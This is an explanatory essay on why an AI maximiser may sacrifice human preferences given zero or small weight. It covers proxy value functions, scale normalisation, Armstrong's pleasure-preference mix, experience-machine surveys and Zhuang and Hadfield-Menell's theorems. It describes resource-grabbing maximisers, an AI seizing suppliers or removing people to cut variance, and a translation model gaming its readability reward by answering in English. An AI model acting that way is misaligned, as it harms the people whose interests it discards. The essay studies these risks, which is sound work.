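# Why an AI should not give any human preference zero weight, and how small a weight can safely be

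## Value functions, weights and what maximising does to whatever is left out

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Much of its theory treats an AI as a maximiser, a system that scores every possible outcome with a number and then acts to bring about the highest-scoring outcome it can reach. People want many things at once, so the score has to combine them, usually by giving each thing a weight and adding up the results. An old worry in the field is that a maximiser will give up anything with a weight of zero if keeping it gets in the way of something that does count, however much people would mind. It is much less clear whether a small weight would protect it.

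A *value function*, also called a utility function, is a scoring rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A *preference* here is anything a person wants or cares about. An *attribute* is one feature of the world that people care about, such as health or quiet. Suppose a city planner must choose among five road plans, and residents care about two attributes: how many minutes each plan saves on an average commute, and how many decibels quieter it makes their homes at night.

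| Plan | Minutes saved | Decibels quieter | Score, time 50 : quiet 50 | Score, time 95 : quiet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 12 | 0 | 6.0 | 11.40 |
| Ring road | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 8.80 |
| Traffic calming | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.20 |
| One-way system | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.10 |
| Car-free centre | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The last two columns are weighted sums. The planner multiplies the minutes by one *weight* and the decibels by another, then adds the products. The two weights total 100 per cent. The ring road wins when the weights are equal, but the expressway wins easily when time gets 95 per cent of the weight.

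The one-way system loses under any weights because traffic calming beats it on both attributes. The other four plans form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible outcomes from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. A maximiser whose score rises with every attribute always chooses an outcome on the frontier, and the weights determine which one.

So far the planner's score has matched the residents' wishes, but in practice the score an AI maximises is a *proxy* for what people want and differs from it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalises this. Humans have a value function *f*, and training gives the AI its own value function *g*. The developers can guarantee only that *g* resembles *f* in some specified way, and any *g* that does so counts as a proxy for *f*.

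A *subset proxy* leaves out at least one attribute that people care about, as when a planner scores plans on commuting time alone. A *trade-off proxy* includes every attribute but exchanges them at the wrong rates. In an example from Cross and colleagues, people value outcomes at 2*a* + *b* while the AI maximises *a* + 2*b*. Both functions increase with *a* and *b*, but the AI will tend to choose outcomes with more *b* where people would have chosen more *a*.

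### Why a weight needs a scale

A weight of 50 per cent means nothing until we know the units of what it multiplies. Suppose the planner's office starts to record noise in half-decibels. Every figure in the quiet column doubles, although nothing in the city changes, and the 50:50 planner now picks traffic calming (10 points) over the ring road (9.5). With *m* for minutes and *d* for decibels, the new score is 0.5*m* + 0.5 × 2*d*, which ranks the plans as a 33:67 split would have on the old scale. Doubling the numbers on one scale doubles that attribute's influence relative to the other. If the office records time in seconds instead, the influence of time grows sixtyfold, and the 50:50 planner picks the expressway.

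Value functions have no correct unit that would solve this problem. A person's choices, even between gambles, leave the zero point and the unit open, much as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Normalisation* puts different preferences on a common scale so that their weights have a fixed meaning. In their simplest model, Cross and colleagues use a scale from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best. The planner could do something similar by dividing each column by its largest entry, but the results would then depend on which options are listed. If the car-free centre drops off the list, the largest entry for quiet falls from 9 to 8, and each decibel counts for more.

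Choosing a scale is harder still when the preferences belong to different people. A resident who drives to work may want the expressway at eight in the morning and silence at eleven at night, while her neighbour may own no car and want only the silence. The weighted sum treats the conflict within the driver and the conflict between the neighbours alike. But the planner can put the driver's two preferences on one scale by asking how many extra minutes of travel she would accept to reduce the noise by a decibel. No single person can make that trade for both her and her neighbour, so a common scale for the two of them has to come from a judgement about fairness.

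Engineers who train language models run into the scale problem. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied a common training method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and added the two. The readability scores varied more from answer to answer, so they dominated. One model, a version of Llama, rose from 0.67 to 0.90 on readability but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 on accuracy. In one example it returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

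Their explanation is that, when the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, even though the rewards are weighted equally. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them brings both correlations to 0.71. With that change, the Llama model scored 0.66 on accuracy and 0.69 on readability, and an AI judge preferred its output to the original model's in 68.8 per cent of comparisons, against 35.6 per cent without the change.

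Even when objectives are measured on a common scale, the weight a designer gives one may differ from its influence in training. *GDPO* (2026), another paper on training with several rewards, reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. A perfect maximiser would not do this. The discrepancy comes from how the model learns, so conclusions about ideal weighted sums may not hold for trained systems.

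### Russell's observation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of what happens to neglected attributes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge.org. He wrote that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

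Indifference to an attribute leads to extremes because attributes compete for the same resources. A planner who scores only speed has nothing against quiet, but the land, money and road space that keep a street quiet could also move traffic faster. The planner will keep moving those resources to traffic as long as doing so saves another second.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, show the mechanism in a toy world called the "Bit Universe", which consists of regions, each a string of bits. An agent can permanently destroy a bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its score is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by that region's weight, summed over all regions. If one region has a weight of zero and the others start with enough 0s to be worth flipping, every optimal plan burns all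 the bits in the zero-weight region, or all but one. This is because any plan that leaves two bits there unburnt can be improved. If a 0 remains in a region that counts, the agent could burn one of the spare bits and use the energy to flip that 0 to a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burnt a bit in a region that counts, and it could have burnt a spare one instead.

The damage grows with *optimisation power*, meaning how thoroughly an agent can search for and bring about outcomes that score highly. Cross and colleagues represent it by a number *k*. In one version of their model, the chance of each outcome is proportional to its starting chance multiplied by *e* raised to the power *k* times its score. In the road example, the five plans are equally likely at the start and the score counts only minutes, so quiet has zero weight. At *k* = 0 the choice is random and residents can expect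 5.4 decibels of extra quiet. At *k* = 0.1 they can expect 4.2. At *k* = 1 the expressway has a 95 per cent chance of being chosen and the expected gain in quiet is only about a quarter of a decibel.

### When the neglected thing survives

Russell wrote "often", and there are exceptions. Maximising puts no pressure on an attribute that uses no contested resource. If residents would like green street signs and green paint costs the same as any other, a planner who ignores the colour gains nothing by denying it to them, so whether they get it is a matter of luck. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Very different very adequate outcomes* (2019) describes another case, in which pleasure and the satisfaction of other preferences stop competing because an effective happy pill supplies the pleasure and leaves people free to pursue everything else.

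An attribute is also safe while it rises along with whatever the agent maximises. A metro line might cut commuting times and take cars off the road, so a planner interested only in speed would build it and the city would grow quieter. But once the planner has used up the options that improve both speed and quiet, the remaining ones lie along the Pareto frontier, where more speed means less quiet, and the planner has no reason to stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, maximising any incomplete proxy must eventually leave people worse off.

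Giving an AI a modest target can still push it to seek unusual control over the world, as Armstrong finds in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. In his example, an AI is told to make 15 widgets, and ordinary methods yield between 10 and 15. Suppose its score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then minus the variance of *v*, minus the squared gap between the average of *v* and 15. Ordinary work closes the gap, but in an uncertain world the AI can always reduce the variance further by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers, or removing people who might interfere. How much this matters presumably depends on how much a little less variance is worth compared with what the AI must give up to get it, which the formula alone does not settle.

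Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful resources elsewhere would not stop a powerful agent from taking the ones people need. An agent that gives a region no weight leaves it alone only if stripping it would use up more resources than it yields, and they doubt this holds for the Earth, where a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Similarly, the agent in their model trades with people for as long as trade brings in more than taking their resources would. They assume an agent that can find and carry out the best available plan. They acknowledge that no real system maximises perfectly, and that their model cannot be used to predict when a limited one would start to behave like this.

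### Zero weight and small weight

Is it ruinous to give a preference zero weight, and how small can a positive weight be before the result is just as bad? Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Armstrong, whose argument concerns a mix of pleasure and preference satisfaction, calls a weighting *extreme* when it gives some preference zero weight. He rejects extreme weightings with some confidence but is openly vague about how close to them is too close.

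The Bit Universe shows why the vagueness is hard to remove. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent which cares somewhat about a region will still take resources from it if they at least cover what extraction uses and raise the score elsewhere by more than the region's condition could ever contribute. A positive weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a region will be left alone, and the outcome doesn't depend only on the size of the weight. If a low-weight region has a bit already set to 1, and a high-weight region has a 0 that needs energy to become a 1, the agent burns the first bit to flip the second. If there is also a spare 0 in a third region of middling weight, the agent burns that instead, because a 0 adds nothing to the score, and the low-weight bit survives with its weight unchanged.

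The planner's table has the same feature. With a 5 per cent weight on quiet, the planner builds the expressway, as at zero, and changes plan only when the weight passes 37.5 per cent (31 per cent if the planner first divides each column by its largest entry). A sixth plan, the expressway with noise barriers, would save 11.9 minutes and make homes 3 decibels quieter. At zero weight the planner still leaves out the barriers, because doing so saves commuters six more seconds. When the weight on quiet is between about 3.2 and 59 per cent, the planner builds the expressway with barriers. Above that range, the planner chooses the ring road, which is quieter still.

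## Armstrong's mix of preference satisfaction and pleasure

The planner kept some quiet at a weight of 5 per cent because noise barriers cost commuters almost nothing. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected similar compromises to be open to an AI that shapes a person's whole future. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, his essay of August 2019, the AI maximises

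*U*(*q*) = *q* × *U*ₚ + (1 − *q*) × *U*ₕ

where *U*ₚ is a value function that somehow expresses the person's preferences, *U*ₕ measures her pleasure, and *q* is the weight on preferences.

Armstrong puts no numbers on the outcomes, so the following case is invented. An AI can give a writer one of four lives. She wants above all to finish a great novel, but hard work on it makes her unhappy. Her preference satisfaction and her pleasure are each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

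| Life | Preferences (*U*ₚ) | Pleasure (*U*ₕ) | Score, *q* = 5% | Score, *q* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bliss, no writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Contented amateur | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.430 |
| Working novelist | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.524 | 0.956 |
| Masterpiece in constant misery | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

With *q* at 5 per cent, the AI makes her a contented amateur, and at 95 per cent it makes her a working novelist. This roughly matches what Armstrong expects. At 5 per cent, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their wishes where doing so does not make them unhappy. At 95 per cent, it carries out any wish that does not cause huge misery. Over the whole future of the universe, the two settings could lead to very different worlds, but he thinks neither would be the kind of disaster that maximising a random value function would bring. People would care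 about the value of *q*, but he doubts that many would risk the survival of the universe to change it within that range.

If preferences get less than about 2.4 per cent of the weight, the writer gets permanent bliss, and if they get more than about 96.2 per cent, she gets the masterpiece and the misery. Armstrong calls the first outcome a clear disaster, because people would be happy but nothing they wanted would affect what happened to them. He is less sure about the second. A person could end up always miserable with every wish granted, but most people wish to be happy, and an AI that follows their preferences would take this into account. This would not protect someone who is miserable and still would not choose to change it, and Armstrong gives some forms of depression as an example.

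All of this assumes the two goals compete. If Armstrong's happy pill let the writer finish her masterpiece in a state of bliss, that life would score 1 on both scales, and the AI would choose it at any weight above zero on her preference. At zero weight, that life would tie with permanent bliss, and the AI would have no reason to prefer either.

Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, objected that *U*ₚ already includes pleasure, because pleasure is one of the things people prefer. Suppose it makes up 30 per cent of *U*ₚ. At *q* = 100 per cent, pleasure still has 30 per cent of the weight, so the AI would not ignore the writer's misery. At 50 per cent it has 65 per cent, because the formula counts it twice. At 5 per cent it has 96.5 per cent, which leaves 3.5 per cent for everything else she wants. If he is right, only a low *q* is extreme, and a mix that looks even favours pleasure. Armstrong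 had partly allowed for this by calling a high *q* only a possible disaster. A high *q* could still be extreme for his depressed person, whose preferences may give her own happiness little or no weight.

### What "adequate" is for

Armstrong needs a wide range of acceptable weights because his essay serves a larger project, in which an AI works out one person's often conflicting preferences and combines them into a single value function. He describes two stages in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The AI first identifies the small mental models in which a person judges one situation better than another, for example when comparing going to the cinema with a friend to going alone. It then combines the preferences in these models. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, such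 as a wish for the economy to grow. It combines those about the person's own identity, such as a wish to believe only the truth, more smoothly, so that none of them loses too much.

Somebody has to decide how to group the fragments, how to extend them to situations the person has never considered, and what scale to put them on. Often nothing in the person's own mind settles these choices. Armstrong hopes they will not matter much, because any reasonable set of them should produce a value function that avoids disaster. The project would have little chance if only one weighting in a thousand were acceptable.

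Armstrong's earlier essay, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, defines an adequate result more carefully. The result must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and any value she holds strongly must strongly influence the final function unless her other values strongly oppose it. Hedonic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, fails the second condition, and Armstrong gives it as an example of a theory that achieves elegance by ignoring vast parts of what people value. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he judges that the risk of losing valuable preferences far outweighs any gain in simplicity. The 2019 essay asks only that an outcome avoid disaster and be clearly better than maximising a random value function, which is a low standard that leaves open how good a future has to be.

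Armstrong also expects rough approximations to do well. His example is an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people would obviously reject such loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should see that too. A commenter objected that an AI's intelligence does not show that a value function somebody else built for it is sound. Armstrong replied that he meant an AI approximating a sound definition of what people want. The example is therefore no reason to trust an AI whose definition is itself wrong.

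Armstrong's earlier scheme allows a weight to reach zero in one case. If a person likes bacon and wants to stay slim, the AI multiplies each preference by how strongly she holds it and adds the results. If she also thinks "I'm not worried about my weight", the AI lowers the weight on slimness, possibly to zero but never below, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat. Armstrong's case against extremes presumably does not cover this, because the person herself has disowned the preference and no one else would mind its loss.

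### Dai's question about 5 per cent

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI alignment, found the essay too vague. He asked why a *q* of 5 per cent is not already close enough to 0 to cause a disaster. He also wanted to know how far *U*ₚ would fall if *q* went from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, and why Armstrong expected that answer.

When *q* is 5 per cent, the AI lets the writer be a contented amateur because that life gives up only a hundredth of the available pleasure. If its pleasure score were 0.95 instead, the AI would not choose it until *q* reached about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, she would get permanent bliss and never write a word. Armstrong's range is therefore safe only if the first steps away from pure pleasure sacrifice very little of it, and the formula doesn't guarantee this.

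Dai then compared the loss to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent catastrophe. If the move to 5 per cent halves *U*ₚ, and *U*ₚ turns out to be the correct value function, then the move is as bad as a 50 per cent existential risk. A future worth 0.5 for certain has the same expected value as an even chance of a future worth 1 or a catastrophe worth 0. In the table, the writer's preference score falls from 1.00 to 0.40, which on Dai's reasoning would match a 60 per cent risk. Dai asked whether Armstrong really considered that adequate.

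The comparison depends on where zero is set on the scale. If a catastrophe scores −1, a fall from 1 to 0.5 is only as bad as a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. That is still a very large risk, so Dai's point holds. Someone who is sure that *U*ₚ is right should be willing to take large risks to change *q*, which Armstrong thought few people would do.

Armstrong replied that he found it hard to see what it would mean for *U*ₚ to be "correct". People have a bit of *U*ₚ and a bit of *U*ₕ in them, and their preferences are too incomplete for any value of *q* to be the true one. They can judge a value of *q* only by their other preferences, which are just as incomplete. Another commenter noted that many different functions have an equal claim to be *U*ₚ, because they extend people's everyday behaviour to unfamiliar situations about equally well.

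This weakens the comparison with existential risk, which depends on there being one correct scale for measuring the loss. It does less to answer Dai's first question, because an AI at 5 per cent either would or would not leave the writer any time for her novel, even if no value of *q* is the true one.

Armstrong accepted that he had been vague and tried again. He wrote that people seem to mind the loss of a preference much more than they value a gain, and that they often have a much clearer idea of what they want to avoid. Since a maximiser tends to sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out, he thought that a weighted mix captures what people want better than any single preference does. He thought that a *smooth minimum*, which combines preferences but depends mostly on the worst-satisfied one, might do better still. Under a plain minimum, the writer's bliss and her miserable masterpiece both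 score 0, the amateur's life scores 0.40, and the working novelist's life scores 0.50, so the AI makes her a working novelist.

The claim about losses affects how much a small weight can protect. To the less favourable case, in which the amateur's life scores 0.95 on pleasure, we can add a fifth life of near-bliss with one evening of writing a week, which scores 0.10 on preferences and 0.99 on pleasure. With a 5 per cent weight on preferences, the AI still chooses permanent bliss, by 0.950 to about 0.946. But if the AI uses the square root of the preference score, a fall from 0.10 to zero lowers the result by about 0.32, while a rise from 0.90 to 1.00 adds only 0.05. The AI then chooses the life with the evening of writing, by 0.956 to 0.950. If people do mind a total loss this much more than a partial one, a small weight can protect more than Dai feared. How much it protects when goals share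 a budget depends on how quickly returns diminish.

Armstrong also argued against the extremes because any formal theory that supported an extreme weighting would have to reject the preferences people actually have, and he saw no reason to follow such a theory. Near an extreme, he thought the important thing was for every preference to have some positive influence on the future, and he conceded that changing a weight from 1 per cent to 5 per cent might not mean much.

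Some people do seem to want an extreme, though. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong says he has the impression that some believers in total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, strongly prefer the pure theory to a mix with even 0.01 per cent of something else. His scheme could record this as another value, a wish for a simple population ethics. But that value concerns the final function as a whole, and he lists it among the cases he does not yet know how to handle.

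### Wentworth's objection about scales

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the choice of scale can distort Armstrong's mix, as it distorted the planner's. Suppose preference satisfaction runs from 0 to 10, pleasure runs from −990 for the worst agony to +10 for the greatest bliss, and a person would trade one point of either for one point of the other. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, as in the table of four lives, means dividing preference satisfaction by 10 and pleasure by 1,000. In a 50:50 mix, a point of preference satisfaction is then worth 0.05 and a point of pleasure only 0.0005.

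So in the ordinary range, where pleasure lies between 0 and 10, a nominal weight of 50 per cent on pleasure acts like a weight of about 1 per cent. Armstrong's whole range, from 5 to 95 per cent, acts like a range from 0.05 to 16 per cent. At 50 per cent, the AI would let this person's pleasure fall from +10 to −89 to gain her one more point of preference satisfaction, though by her own rate of exchange she would lose far more than she gained. The mix does protect her from the lowest levels of pleasure, because the AI would give up as much as 9.9 of the 10 points of preference satisfaction to keep her from falling from 0 to −990.

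Armstrong has written several essays on how to choose a scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* covers the rescaling used here, which he calls *min-max* normalisation, and some alternatives. Min-max sets the scale by the gap between perfect utopia and perfect dystopia. He doubts that the dystopia should matter and worries that counting it invites extortion. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he interprets the method as measuring how much you would pay to stop a nemesis, who wants the exact opposite of what you want, from making all the decisions. Only a nemesis would bring about an outcome like the −990 in the example, yet that outcome sets the scale for everyday pleasures.

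*Mean-max* normalisation replaces the nemesis with a random policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. It measures the gap between the best policy for a value function and a random one. Armstrong says in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that he has long liked this method because it gives each function an equal chance of moving the outcome in its favour. He objects that nobody has a clear definition of a random policy. Two other methods are based on how much scores vary across outcomes. One equalises their variance, which amounts to the correction Ichihara and colleagues made to their translation rewards. The other equalises the mean difference, which is the average gap between the scores of two outcomes picked at random. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equalising variance as the method that most plausibly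 gives every person or theory an "equal say".

The methods can give pleasure very different weights. In the table below, preference satisfaction varies evenly between 0 and 10 across possible futures. Pleasure does the same, except in a few futures where it falls to −990. The last two columns show the weight pleasure actually has, point for point, in a nominally 50:50 mix.

| Method | What sets the scale | Agony in 1 future in 100 | Agony in 1 future in a million |
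|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Best minus worst | 1% | 1% |
| Mean-max | Best minus average | 25% | 50% |
| Variance | Standard deviation | 3% | 49% |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two futures | 13% | 50% |

When agony is very rare, three of the methods nearly recover the person's own rate of exchange. When it is merely uncommon, they give figures from 3 to 25 per cent. Anyone who calls 5 per cent safe therefore has to specify the method and the futures they are counting. A smooth minimum has the same problem, because it also depends on comparing a score for pleasure with a score for preferences.

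Armstrong's agenda contains a way to avoid Wentworth's problem for a single person. The AI could use her own mental rate of exchange between the things she wants, as the planner could with the driver. This would work wherever she has such a rate. But Armstrong said in the Future of Life Institute interview that people often have no settled preferences about situations they have never encountered, and an AI with the whole future to arrange would create many such situations.

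### Surveys on the experience machine

Armstrong takes it as clear that people would reject a future of pleasure alone. The closest thing to a test of this claim is the *experience machine*, a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, neuropsychologists can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick assumed that most people would refuse to plug in. Many philosophers have treated this refusal as decisive against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself.

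Most people refuse to enter the machine in the original scenario. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave it to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. Most philosophers refuse too. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents would not enter the machine and 13 per cent would. But some refusals have little to do with valuing anything besides pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's test did not accept the terms of the story. They worried, for instance, that the machine might break down.

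Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told students that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. If people simply prefer reality, most should say yes. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose their real life when told nothing about it, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they have known, real or not, and attributed this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. Each version had only 24 students, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the result for the reversed machine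 in general, but that figure comes from the prison version, where reality was also much less pleasant than the machine.

To reduce the bias, Weijers asked 77 students about a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. Only about 45 per cent thought reality would be better for him, a difference of roughly 40 percentage points from the result for Nozick's scenario. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 12 of those points to balancing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions.

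Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris's machine life was also far more pleasant than his real one, so someone could value reality and still think that Boris should give it up for so much extra pleasure. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the survey badly flawed because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself, which is fairly good evidence that most of them gave something other than pleasure a positive weight.

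It provides little evidence about the size of the weight. De Brigard's figures are more useful, although the groups were tiny. About 87 per cent preferred the machine to prison, but only half preferred it to Monaco. Rowland takes this to mean that many people value both pleasure and reality and give pleasure more weight. Armstrong's formula would describe such people with a low but positive *q*.

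People may want to keep something other than reality itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 71 per cent of people refused a machine but only 47 per cent refused a pill. The pill gives pleasure without changing how a person perceives the world, so she gives up less by taking it. In Weijers's later survey of American adults, 58 per cent of 140 people turned down a machine that offered a much more enjoyable life. Only 32 per cent of another 101 people turned it down when told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) suggests that relationships matter more to people than reality does, and questions whether wanting to keep them is a bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again points to status quo bias and risk aversion as possible reasons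 for refusing.

A future of pleasure alone is therefore less clearly repugnant than Armstrong assumes, at least when people imagine it as a machine they may choose for themselves. But the machine offers more than his *q* = 0, because it simulates friends and achievements, and anyone who plugs in has had a preference respected. An AI that gave preferences no weight would not ask for anyone's consent, and it would have no reason to simulate friends or achievements if plain bliss scored higher.

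Status quo bias also does less harm to Armstrong's argument than to Nozick's. Nozick needed the refusals to show that reality is good for people, and a dislike of change cannot show that. Armstrong counts whatever a person wants, including a wish to keep the life she has, unless she disowns it. But if an AI had already put her in the machine, the same dislike of change might well make her refuse to leave, so neither her refusal nor her contentment would show that she would ever have agreed to go in.

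## A recommender system that ignores two of the four things people want

So far, the case against zero weights has depended on how people feel about particular futures, such as a life spent in Nozick's tank. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a more general reason to expect harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes and gives an AI a subset proxy, which leaves out at least one of them. The AI then changes the world step by step for as long as it can raise the proxy's score. They ask when this is bound to end badly for the person, whatever method the AI uses.

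Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system, which chooses the posts and videos that users of a platform see. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The value of the platform is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the designer cannot have unlimited amounts of all four. The model represents this limit by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to at most 100.

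The platform starts with a chronological or random feed, which is good for diversity and well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers therefore score the system on revenue plus engagement quality and leave out diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot what happens next. The numbers here are invented to fit their constraint. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the platform starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being. The squares add up to 100, the most the constraint allows, and the total value is 16. The system then raises revenue and engagement quality together by lowering diversity and well-being equally.

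| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, when revenue is 1 and diversity is 7, a small rise in revenue lowers diversity by only a seventh as much. When both are 5, diversity falls as much as revenue rises, and beyond that point the platform loses more than it gains. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, diversity falls about seven times as much as revenue rises, but the system still makes the trade because it gives diversity zero weight. The final step in the table raises the proxy score by 0.14 and removes the last 2 points of diversity and well-being.

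The platform ends at 14.14 whichever two attributes the designers choose. If they had picked diversity and well-being, the total would have fallen from the beginning. With three attributes in the proxy, the platform would end at 17.3, better than where it started, and with one it would end at 10. By this measure, a zero weight is not always ruinous, because high revenue can make up for the complete absence of well-being in a sum. If people's values were closer to Armstrong's plain minimum, the starting state would score 1 and the final state 0.

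### Why the omitted attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 covers any number of attributes, each with a lowest possible value. Every state requires some amount of resources, which rises with every attribute and changes continuously, and the AI can bring about only states that require no more than a fixed amount. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes. If the AI's changes settle on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

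To see why, suppose the recommender has settled in a state where diversity is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would reduce the cost and free some of the budget, without changing the proxy score, which doesn't include diversity. Because cost changes continuously, some small increase in revenue would fit within the freed budget and raise the proxy score. A higher score was therefore possible, which contradicts the assumption that the recommender keeps going until it reaches the highest possible score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the same kind of argument about spare bits in the Bit Universe.

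The proof doesn't depend on how the AI searches or on what people value. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that it therefore also applies to a proxy that people adopt only because it has usually correlated with what they want. Someone who cares about *x* but maximises *y*, because the two have tended to rise together, will lose *x* in the same way once the AI starts giving up *x* to get more *y*.

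The proof depends on the AI being able to lower each attribute separately and use what it saves. On a real platform, miserable users might leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. A system that maximised revenue would then have a reason to keep well-being above its floor. This can't happen in the model, where every combination of attributes within the budget is available. Theorem 1 also covers only the end of the process. It doesn't show how long the AI takes to get there, and Neth notes that working this out would require further assumptions about the path.

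### Theorem 2 and diminishing returns

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a state with every omitted attribute at its floor need not be bad. Their Theorem 2 identifies when it must be, using a condition that does not involve the floors. For every level of value, the states that reach at least that level at a cost within the budget must form a *compact* set. For states described by a list of numbers, this means that the set does not stretch to infinity in any direction and includes its own boundary. Roughly, any change that goes far enough in one direction either exceeds the budget or becomes undesirable.

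Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if subset proxies can do unlimited damage. This means that for any proxy, any attribute it omits and any level of value, however low, maximising the proxy will bring the total value down to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to damage extends the argument for Theorem 1. The feasible states worth at least 10 form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. Starting from that state, the AI can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an included one, if the floor is low enough. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least 10, so it must be worth less than 10, and so must every feasible state that scores higher. The same reasoning works for −10 or −1,000, with a lower floor each time.

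Neth gives a small example with two attributes, *x* for happiness and *y* for beauty. The true value is *x* + *y*, the cost is 2ˣ + 2ʸ, the budget is 20, and the proxy is *x* alone. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the AI ends with *y* at 0 and *x* at about 4.25. If *y* could fall to −10, the AI would lower it that far and raise *x* only to about 4.32, for a true value of about −5.7. With a floor of −100, the true value would be about −95.7. However low *y* goes, *x* can never reach 4.33, because 2ˣ alone would then exceed the budget.

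The recommender cannot do this much damage. The total still falls below its starting value, but not without limit, because the constraint adds up squares. A value of −3 uses as much of the budget as a value of 3, so pushing diversity below zero would leave less for revenue, and the system would stop at zero even if the floor were far lower. Strictly speaking, the example breaks the model's rule that raising any attribute uses more of the budget, since going from −3 to −2 uses less.

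When the compactness condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra value from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost. In the recommender example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*), which is 0.5 at 1, 0.1 at 5 and about 0.07 at 7. Each point of revenue is worth as much as the one before but uses more of the budget. Sensitivity can also fall because people care less about each further unit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity approaches zero without ever rising as the attribute increases. The proof assumes that value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the cost of a further unit never becomes negligible.

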